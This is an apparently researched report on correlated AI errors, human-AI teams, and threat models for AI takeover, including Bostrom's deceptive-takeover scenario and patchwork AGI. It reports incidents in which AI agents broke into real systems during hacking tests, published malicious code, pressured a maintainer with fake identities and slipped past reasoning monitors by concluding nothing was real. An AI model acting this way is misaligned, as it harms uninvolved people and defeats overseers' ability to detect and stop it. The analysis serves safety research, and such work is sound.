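Good models often agree simply because they are both right, so Goel and colleagues had to correct for this. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. If two models with that accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91 percent, which is halfway from 82 to 100, their similarity is 0.5. Their full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favor and how strongly.

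Similar mistakes bias the results when one model grades another's answers. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71 percent of questions correctly and one of Meta's Llama models 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen scored 41 percent and the Llama 51 percent. Judges also favored unrelated models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias.

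Shared judgments can also deny people a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for a similar job. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but if the first model underrated a good one, the next was unlikely to correct the mistake.

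### How many opinions a panel is worth

The statistician Leslie Kish's formula converts a panel of k judges with an average error correlation c into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

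The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On a second set of sentences, the vote scored 77.7 percent and the best model 84.2 percent, so the weaker models lowered the panel's accuracy. More sophisticated weighting of the votes barely helped. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

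Kohli tested whether the models simply struggled with the same hard sentences, using disagreement among 100 people to measure difficulty. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the shortfall on the first set. Much of the overlap must therefore come from something else, possibly including sentences that are hard for models but not for people.

Panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes. But the comparison favors people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of the 100 people had chosen. If most of them shared a misconception, it became the correct answer, so the test can't detect the errors that people are most likely to make together.

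Combining models from different companies helps less than a buyer might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a statement as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Accuracy mattered at least as much, as the formula for two checkers implies, and it varied widely between models.

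With three or more checkers, the correlation between each pair's errors doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same fault. Suppose faults come in four equally common types. If Ann misses types 1 and 2, Ben misses 1 and 3, and Cara misses 1 and 4, all three miss type 1, which is a quarter of all faults. If Cara misses 2 and 3 instead, no fault gets past all three. In both cases, each checker misses half the faults and every pair has an error correlation of zero.

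In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 got 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, could have got those problems right. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and errors in the answer key would look the same as shared failures.

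Chen also tested routers, programs that select which model answers each question. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7 percent. The trained routers achieved almost none of this gain. When Chen used a language model as the router and gave it a description of every model's strengths, it sent every question to the best model overall.

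Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because that pattern looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

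### Teams of people and AI

People and language models learn in very different ways, so a person might make a better partner for a model than another model would. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on teams of people and AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. Compared with the better of the two, teams tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creative tasks, such as writing.

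How well the teams did depended on how skilled the people were relative to the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent alone and the team 69 percent. This may be because people who know more than the AI about a subject can also tell when to ignore it. The experiments mostly used older and weaker AI systems, but people still have to judge when to ignore newer ones.

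Shi and colleagues studied the question more recently, using tasks related to AI safety. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some involved judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which statements about a country's customs were true. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer of three raters for each item. They chose the tasks because they are hard for models, so the accuracy figures don't describe AI in general.

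People working without AI help got 62.5 percent of the items right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3 percent. The two often succeeded on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router, which would pick a correct source whenever there was one, would raise accuracy to 78.0 percent. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test items, people also made better partners for Sonnet than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did. A perfect router would have scored 79.1 percent with Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9 percent with Sonnet and Gemini. People were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets, so the best partner for a model is not necessarily the most accurate one.

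### Why combining people and AI gained so little

Real routers achieved almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Some combinations did beat the better source. Across all test items, the best way of combining Sonnet with unaided people scored 68.0 percent, against 67.0 percent for Sonnet alone.

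A router that chooses between the human's answer and Sonnet's can improve accuracy only on the 28.2 percent of items where exactly one of them is right. Always choosing Sonnet's answer is correct on 55 percent of those items. A router that chose correctly on 60 percent of them would raise overall accuracy only from 65.3 to 66.7 percent, because the correct human answers it gained would be partly offset by the correct Sonnet answers it rejected.

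The routers had only weak signals of whether an answer was right. When a question Sonnet got right was paired with one it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was 68 percent for Gemini's confidence and 64 percent for agreement among the human raters.

Confident errors did the most damage. One rule chose the source that answered more consistently, or the AI if they tied. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, people had correctly refused, but the rule chose Sonnet's answer because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. Another rule, fitted to training data, always chose Gemini and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made to Gemini's answers.

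Part of the apparent opportunity may also have been luck. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each will be right half the time, and at least one will be right 75 percent of the time. A perfect router would therefore score 75 percent even though both people were guessing. Some of the 12.7 percent of items that only people got right must be lucky guesses, as must some of the items that only Sonnet got right, and no real router could recognize them.

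Shi and colleagues also tested giving raters AI help before they answered. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 percent without help to 61.7 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 percent with Gemini's subtasks. But on items Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of raters' joint answers fell from 36.7 percent to 20.6 percent with its suggestions. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with its subtasks. These losses don't show in the average because accuracy rose on items the AI got right. With Sonnet's suggestions, people could correct it on only about 7 percent of all items, down from 12.7 percent without them, so even a perfect router would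 have scored about 72 percent instead of 78.

Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to the conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, individual cases suggest how AI help could have misled raters. In one, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The dataset labels this message not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers and an argument that the message obscured the real reason for the trade. All three raters who saw these suggestions called the message deceptive, but they were less confident than the unaided raters.

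Raters who chose from a list of Sonnet's suggestions often missed the right answer even when it was there. On the deception tasks, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, they picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. The list didn't show which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the raters must have been persuaded by its arguments or found the same mistake tempting.

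Gemini's subtasks often left people with little to do. On the questions about customs, it answered 96 percent of the subtasks itself. On a question about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, every subtask answer favored the same reply, and all three raters chose it. Without help, all three had chosen the other reply, which was correct. A rater may mistake such answers for several pieces of evidence that agree, when they all come from one opinion.

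Shi and colleagues suggest having people commit to an answer before seeing any advice, or showing them evidence without the AI's verdict. An earlier fact-checking study found that people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw only the search results and evidence. Both methods are meant to keep people's errors independent of the AI's, which matters more for catching AI mistakes than a small rise in the raters' average accuracy.

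### The case for many AIs

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries will come from varied teams of AI agents and not from a single superintelligent one. They expect three benefits:

- A varied team explores more possible solutions. For this they rely partly on Hong and Page's theorem.
- It is less likely to settle too early on a wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, but a few researchers kept studying bacteria, which turned out to be the cause.
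- Some members can take risks while others check the evidence. The Wright brothers could pursue powered flight while more cautious engineers did not.

They add that human teams pay for such variety with friction and slow communication, whereas AI agents can disagree without falling out.

Singer and Garzino Demo say developers can make agents differ by adding randomness to their answers, giving them different roles, or building them from different data and designs. They think the last method creates the deepest differences. They argue that a model criticizing its own work isn't an independent check, because a gap in its training data will usually affect its criticism too. The experiments on shared errors support this argument, but also suggest that buying models from several companies won't provide much independence. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that even an unusual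 design may not help enough.

The case for mixing different abilities is much stronger for discovery than for oversight. Suppose ten systems each have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 10 percent if they all try the same approach, but rises to 65 percent if their attempts are independent. In mathematics a computer can check each proof, so the team needs only one success. But if the task is to decide whether an AI's message is deceptive, and only one of the ten systems gets it right, a majority vote will be wrong. Shi and colleagues' routers failed for the same reason, since they had no reliable way to identify which source was right.

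A mix of minds therefore makes errors easier to catch if its members are reasonably accurate, fail on different items, and can find out who is right when they disagree. Even if they can't find out, a disagreement can be useful if it prompts someone to investigate. But an attacker could search for cases that every checker misses, as in Go.

### Competing agents with different values

Hector Zenil and colleagues want AI agents to vary in their values as well as their abilities. In a *PNAS Nexus* paper, summarized in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), they argue mathematically that any AI capable enough to count as generally intelligent will do things nobody predicted, so nobody can guarantee that it will always act as people want. Instead of one perfectly controlled system, they propose "agentic neurodivergence", a population of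 agents with different goals that compete, cooperate and restrain one another. If one agent becomes harmful, the others are supposed to counterbalance it.

The impossibility argument rules out a perfect guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that many agents are safer than one. A population of interacting AI agents is also a computing system, and it is at least as hard to predict as its members, so it can't have a perfect guarantee either. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would be safer in practice.

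In one test, Zenil and colleagues told language models to adopt different roles, such as putting human welfare first, putting the environment first or having no particular values. They then asked ethically provocative questions and tried to push the models towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to shift, which also made them harder to correct if they were already wrong. Models that anyone can download shifted more easily and produced a wider range of views. The researchers regard this as a more resilient mix.

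This test can show how easily models shift their stated opinions in a conversation and how much those opinions vary, but not whether the agents would notice that one of them was doing something harmful or be able to stop it. Giving a model a role changes what it says more than what it knows, so two copies of one model in different roles may overlook the same danger. Agents that are easy to influence could be talked into a harmful plan as well as out of one, or could combine their strengths to carry it out.

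A more direct test would give a group of agents real tasks on a closed computer network and secretly instruct one of them to cause damage. Researchers could count how often the others noticed and stopped it, and compare groups of different models with same-sized groups of copies of the best model.

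## Which missing abilities would stop an AI from causing a catastrophe

To take control of a country, an AI system would have to plan months ahead, break into computers, persuade people, raise money and get things built. Some people conclude that an AI with uneven abilities is safer than one with even abilities, because lacking just one of the required abilities would block the whole plan.

Morris and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument. They say a system with large gaps in its abilities depends on people, who would probably oversee it more closely. An attack with a biological weapon also requires both reasoning and knowledge of the field, so one narrow skill would not be enough. They therefore suggest tracking a model's lowest scores as well as its highest, because a rise in the lowest scores may mean the model is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

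Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for the opposite danger, an accident caused by a system with great technical skill and little common sense. Uneven abilities could therefore make a deliberate takeover less likely and a serious accident more likely. Morris and colleagues call for experiments comparing the two effects.

The jaggedness index doesn't show whether an AI's weaknesses would stop it from causing a catastrophe. A system that is very bad at recognizing rhythm could have the same index as one that is very bad at planning, but only the weakness in planning would hinder a takeover. To find out whether a weakness matters, we need a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen and what each step requires.

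### How much one weak step protects

Suppose a threat model has four steps and the AI must succeed at all of them. It has a 99 percent chance at each of the first three and a 5 percent chance at the last:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.049, or 4.9 percent

Perfecting the first three steps would raise the plan's chance of success only to 5 percent, so extra strength where the AI is already strong adds almost no danger. But if its chance of completing the last step rises to 50 percent instead, the whole plan would work 49 percent of the time. The risk would be ten times higher, even though the average of the four chances would rise only from 76 to 87 percent.

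An AI may also get more than one try. If it makes 50 independent attempts with a 4.9 percent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.049)^50 = 0.92, or 92 percent

It needs only 14 attempts for an even chance.

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the last step of an attack always works against one defender in twenty and never against the rest. Fifty attempts on a single defender chosen at random would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while one attempt on each of fifty different defenders would have about a 92 percent chance. The same gap in an AI's abilities can therefore protect one well-defended bank while leaving a country's hospitals exposed.

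People can also stop an AI after a failed attempt. If they notice each failure with probability d and then shut the system down permanently, its chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)d), where p is its chance on a single attempt. With p at 4.9 percent, the result depends heavily on how much people notice:

| Share of failures that people notice | Chance that the AI eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
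| 100% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

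If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30 percent success rate would mean about 96.3 percent reliability at each step, and a 60 percent rate about 98.4 percent. Improving reliability by about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore measured what a model can do when nobody notices its failures, and AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

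### Using one ability to gain another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that gaps would last. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he named six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post written for a reading group on the book, summarizes them:

| Strategic ability | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities |
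| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

An AI that lacked some of these abilities might use the ones it had to get the rest, so the gap would only delay it. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills, and one that was good at hacking could steal money and hire researchers. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has the abilities it lacked. It then pretends to be friendly while it prepares, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

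Bostrom counts an AI as having one of these abilities, which the post calls "superpowers", only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that was only better than any one hacker wouldn't qualify, and it might be caught long before it had used stolen money to fund a research program. The AI research route also needs more than coding. When Epoch AI tried to hand its own research to the best models in October, the models were poor at choosing and interpreting experiments.

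Bostrom also argues that an agent strong in only a few narrow areas could eventually take over much of the reachable universe. But he assumes that the agent is patient, careful about risks to its own existence and unopposed, so his argument leaves open whether a missing ability would stop an AI when people resist it.

The post quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom compares the relationship between a superintelligent computer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether the better comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a far larger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

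In a discussion below the post, one reader imagines an AI that can only trade shares, but does it so well that it acquires much of the world's wealth. Another replies that before that happened, governments would close the stock markets and make buyers sign for shares in person. This is plausible if the AI's gains are easy to see and governments act before it can spend them. They might have much less warning if the AI traded through thousands of accounts.

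### When a gap makes people safer

These arguments suggest that a missing ability protects people from a particular harm only under five conditions:

1. Every route to the harm requires that ability.
2. The AI can't learn it, buy it, or borrow it from tools, people or other AIs.
3. People notice failed attempts and stop further ones.
4. People have the missing ability themselves, along with the authority and time to use it.
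5. Safe behavior doesn't depend on the same ability.

A threat model usually covers one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates catastrophes that an AI causes by pursuing the wrong objective from those that begin with harmful human use, failures within an organization, or competition to deploy AI quickly. These routes require different abilities, so blocking a step on one route reduces the risk from that route alone. If an AI has a 4.9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by one route and a 30 percent chance by another, and the two are independent, the combined chance is 33 percent. Closing the first route completely would lower that only to 30 percent.

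Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to spread, defeat every attempt to intervene, and leave no survivors able to recover. This supports the argument from gaps, because each added requirement is another point where a missing ability could stop the AI. But they also describe permanent disempowerment, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back. This could happen without an AI hacking or deceiving anyone, as long as it was useful enough for people to keep delegating.

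### Claude Mythos Preview and human misuse

A person who wants to cause harm may be able to supply whatever abilities an AI lacks. This was the main worry about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company wouldn't make the model generally available, because the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In June, it extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

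The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each ability separately. Across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics saw little difference between the two models, partly because they looked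 at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use of the model, so much of the rise may be due to people searching harder. A startup reported that even small, freely downloadable models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

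Mythos Preview would have been only slightly safer if it had been no better than older models at finding flaws. An attacker could have found the flaws with another model, or taken them from public lists of problems that many organizations haven't yet fixed, and used Mythos Preview only to write the exploits. The attacker would also provide the target, the plan and the motive. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, calls the question of whether the model is an AGI a red herring, since AI "doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm". He is right about misuse, because gaps in a model's planning or memory reduce the risk that it will carry out an attack by itself, but not the risk from a person who has those abilities and lacks only the skill to write exploits.

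### Patchwork AGI

An AI could also make up for its missing abilities with help from other AIs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. In the paper's example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request and asks a second to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyzes them. The first agent then combines the results.

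Companies have a reason to build such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and a leading model is expensive. Shared technical standards already let agents find and use one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents may also buy skills in online markets, and that a better program for dividing up work could suddenly make a loose network very capable. People might not notice at first, because developers normally test models one at a time.

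Diversity among AIs may help them catch one another's mistakes, but it could also let them make up for the weaknesses that made each one safe alone. Suppose the AI from the four-step example, whose chances of success at each step are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, can work with a second AI whose chances are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.99. Alone, the first succeeds 4.9 percent of the time and the second 12 percent. If the first AI takes the first three steps and the second takes the last, they succeed 96 percent of the time (0.99^4). Even if the handover fails one time in ten, they still succeed 86 percent of the time.

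Combining real systems is harder than this arithmetic suggests. In the experiments on checking errors, programs that sent each question to the model they rated best gained almost nothing, mainly because they couldn't predict which model would be right. But those models had broadly similar abilities. An agent can more easily judge when to use a search engine or a chess program. Patchwork AGI is therefore most plausible where the differences between systems are large and well known, such as a severe gap in an otherwise strong AI.

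People may also supply the abilities an AI lacks. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that sets the goals and hires human experts only for narrow tasks or for work in the physical world. This weakens the reassurance that Morris and colleagues find in an AI's dependence on people, because a worker who carries out one small task may not know its purpose and may have no reason to refuse. Depending on people limits an AI only if some of them understand the plan and can stop it.

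AISI saw a simple form of borrowing in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills on the open internet. Although nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. AISI's *Incident Report* says that later agents found and used them. Nearly all the unauthorized actions in the test came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the agents were probably sharing work more than combining different abilities.

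An AI or its user can also buy more computing power to improve the AI's performance. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance kept rising as they were allowed more computing on each attempt, with no sign of leveling off. A weakness measured with a small computing budget may therefore shrink with a larger one.

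Sometimes an AI overcomes a limitation within weeks, so a failed test may not show a lasting safety barrier. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, the newer version had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

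Tomašev and colleagues propose to keep groups of agents in closed markets, cut off from the internet and from real financial systems, with a person checking any action that would affect the outside world. They would also watch for tasks that a group can solve but no single member can. This monitoring would be a useful addition to current testing, because testers can learn little about what models can do together from a list of each model's gaps.

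### Whether people notice and have time to act

Incidents in 2026 suggest that people can miss even successful attacks. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 records of its models' hacking tests. The models were supposed to attack made-up companies on a closed network, but a setup mistake had left some of them connected to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, starting in April. The two organizations Anthropic had reached hadn't detected anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

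AISI discovered its own incident faster, but still three days after the behavior began. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the tests within about an hour. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had created fake identities to press the person in charge into accepting it, but that person refused. AISI says that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and failed because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

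The model in that case failed at social manipulation, one of Bostrom's six abilities, against a suspicious person who could say no. Supporters of the safety argument hope for this outcome. But this was one attempt on one project, and an agent that approached a thousand projects would need only one careless reviewer to succeed.

Even people who know about a danger may not have time to deal with it. By May, Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic and its partners find more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the work was now limited by how quickly people could confirm, report and repair them. Toner argues that defenders could wait for better AI to help them if all abilities improved together, but that with uneven progress, the tools for attack may arrive well before the tools for defense. She therefore wants people to start building AI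 for cyberdefense and biodefense now.

Uneven AI abilities could also help people prevent a catastrophe. Toner thinks that teams of people and AI may stay useful for a long time because people can cover for AI's weaknesses. That would give people more chances to monitor powerful systems and restrict what they do. Monitoring is less useful, though, if the AI doing it is easy to mislead. Anthropic tested new programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The programs missed the worst of the four incidents because Mythos 5's reasoning included a convincing argument that nothing around it was real.

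### When the missing ability is judgment

In that incident Mythos 5 was meant to break into a fictional company. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install code. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a number, then found an email service that didn't ask for one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database.

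The model had no phone number, which blocked one route, but it found another. Its more serious weakness was in judging its situation. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false beliefs, since it had told them they had no internet access. In a later assessment, it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognize them as signs of a real system.

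So the model had at least some ability to tell a real system from a simulated one, but didn't use it well while pursuing its task. An ability profile could fail to show this weakness. If a tester showed the model one output at a time, the model might score well at recognizing real systems, but that score wouldn't predict what it would do after many hours of trying to win. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the incident, taking severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

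This is close to the Golem Problem, in which an AI has great technical skill but poor judgment about where to use it. Making such a model worse at understanding its situation might make it less able to plot against people, but it would also make it more likely to attack them by mistake.

### Which gaps would help most

Five gaps that people might rely on differ greatly in how easily an AI could get around them:

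| Missing ability | How much protection the gap offers |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Little, if the AI can persuade someone to give it access or use another model that can hack |
| Physical work | Some, but an AI could pay people to do separate tasks without telling them the purpose |
| Long-term memory | Little, if software saves notes and returns them to the model |
| Planning over months and recovering from setbacks | More, because nearly every takeover by an AI acting alone would need this |
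| Judging what is real and permitted | Possibly less than none, because the gap makes accidents more likely |

Planning is the best candidate for an ability whose absence would stop an AI from causing a catastrophe. Morris and colleagues also think a model probably needs some minimum of planning or memory before its other strengths can have a major effect on society. An AI would find it harder to get an unsuspecting person to plan for it than to do manual work for it, because whoever makes the plan has to know what it is for. Planning was also among the weakest abilities of the six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled for workplace tasks.

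A planning gap still has serious limits as a safeguard. Another AI could do the planning, and a human criminal can plan without help. The gap also overlaps with the Golem Problem, since a system that can't think far ahead may not foresee the damage its actions will do. The best evidence on planned attacks comes from networks without active defenders. AISI is now adding active defenses to its simulated networks, which should show whether a model can sustain a long attack after defenders notice it.

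## AI systems made weak in chosen abilities on purpose

The gaps in AI systems' abilities have mostly been accidents of training, and companies are working to close them. Some researchers want developers to choose certain gaps and keep them. A developer could build a system that understands biology but never acts on its own, or one that runs errands online but has no knowledge of how to make weapons. This is possible only if developers can train some abilities without others. Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, but these correlations don't rule that out.

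### Services instead of one general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler set out an early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. Some services would help engineers develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted, including improving AI. Many forecasters had instead imagined advanced AI as one agent that can do everything and pursues long-term goals of its own.

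A service could be far better than people at its task but would lack breadth, control over resources and any goal that outlasts the job. A service that designs circuits and has no goal beyond the current circuit has little reason to acquire money or to stop people from switching it off. Dividing the work among services also gives people more places to inspect it. If a city were planning a railway, one service might propose routes, another might estimate their costs and a third might check both for mistakes, while the council made the decision.

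Drexler meant this partly as a forecast, which has only partly come true. Companies now sell the same model for translation, programming and research. In a 2023 essay, *The Open Agency Model*, he adapted his idea to such models by giving them separate roles, such as proposing or criticizing plans. This keeps the benefit of inspection, but a general model in a narrow role is less reassuring than a system with only narrow abilities, because the general model still has its other abilities if the role fails to restrain it.

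### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, offers a simpler rule in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them), and advises against building any system that is high in all three.

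The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), adopts the same scheme. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its examples include AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has little autonomy or generality, and a robotic lawn mower, which has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but the risk of people losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive.

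Leaving out one property helps because an AI that took over by itself would need all three. Without autonomy it would wait for instructions, without generality it would fail at most steps of the plan, and without intelligence people could outwit it. The Singapore Consensus suggests a way to limit each property:

| Property to limit | Method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect | A setup mistake can leave the sandbox open, as in Anthropic's hacking tests |
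| Generality | Machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a risky field | The suppressed abilities often come back with further training |
| Intelligence | Using a model no more capable than the task requires | Several harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful one |

Unlearning, the second method, limits generality only slightly. A model that has unlearned dangerous biology can still write software, give legal advice and plan a political campaign, so it would remain general in Aguirre's sense. Unlearning is better suited to blocking one route to harm.

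Aguirre's rule also mainly addresses loss of control and does less to prevent human misuse. A model that writes computer exploits only when asked has little autonomy, but a criminal can direct it. Autonomy is also easy to add, because a programmer can write software that carries out a question-answering model's answers, reports the results to it and asks what to do next. Aguirre therefore wants laws as well as careful design. He proposes a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train and run models, strict legal liability for the makers of systems with all three properties, and lighter rules for systems that lack at least one.

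### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio, who helped found deep learning, and colleagues, proposes deliberately withholding agency from AI. The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would have no lasting goals, no built-in awareness of its own situation and no way to act except by giving answers.

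The paper attributes much of the danger from current AI to training that rewards a system for imitating or pleasing people. Such a system may learn to deceive its users, or to protect itself so that it can keep pursuing its goal. A system that scores well only by assigning accurate probabilities has less to gain from doing either.

Scientist AI would also consider several theories at once. Suppose it assigns a 90 percent probability to a theory that a new chemical process is harmless, and 10 percent to a theory that the process will cause an explosion. It would report a 10 percent chance of an explosion, while a system that relied only on the most probable theory would classify the process as safe.

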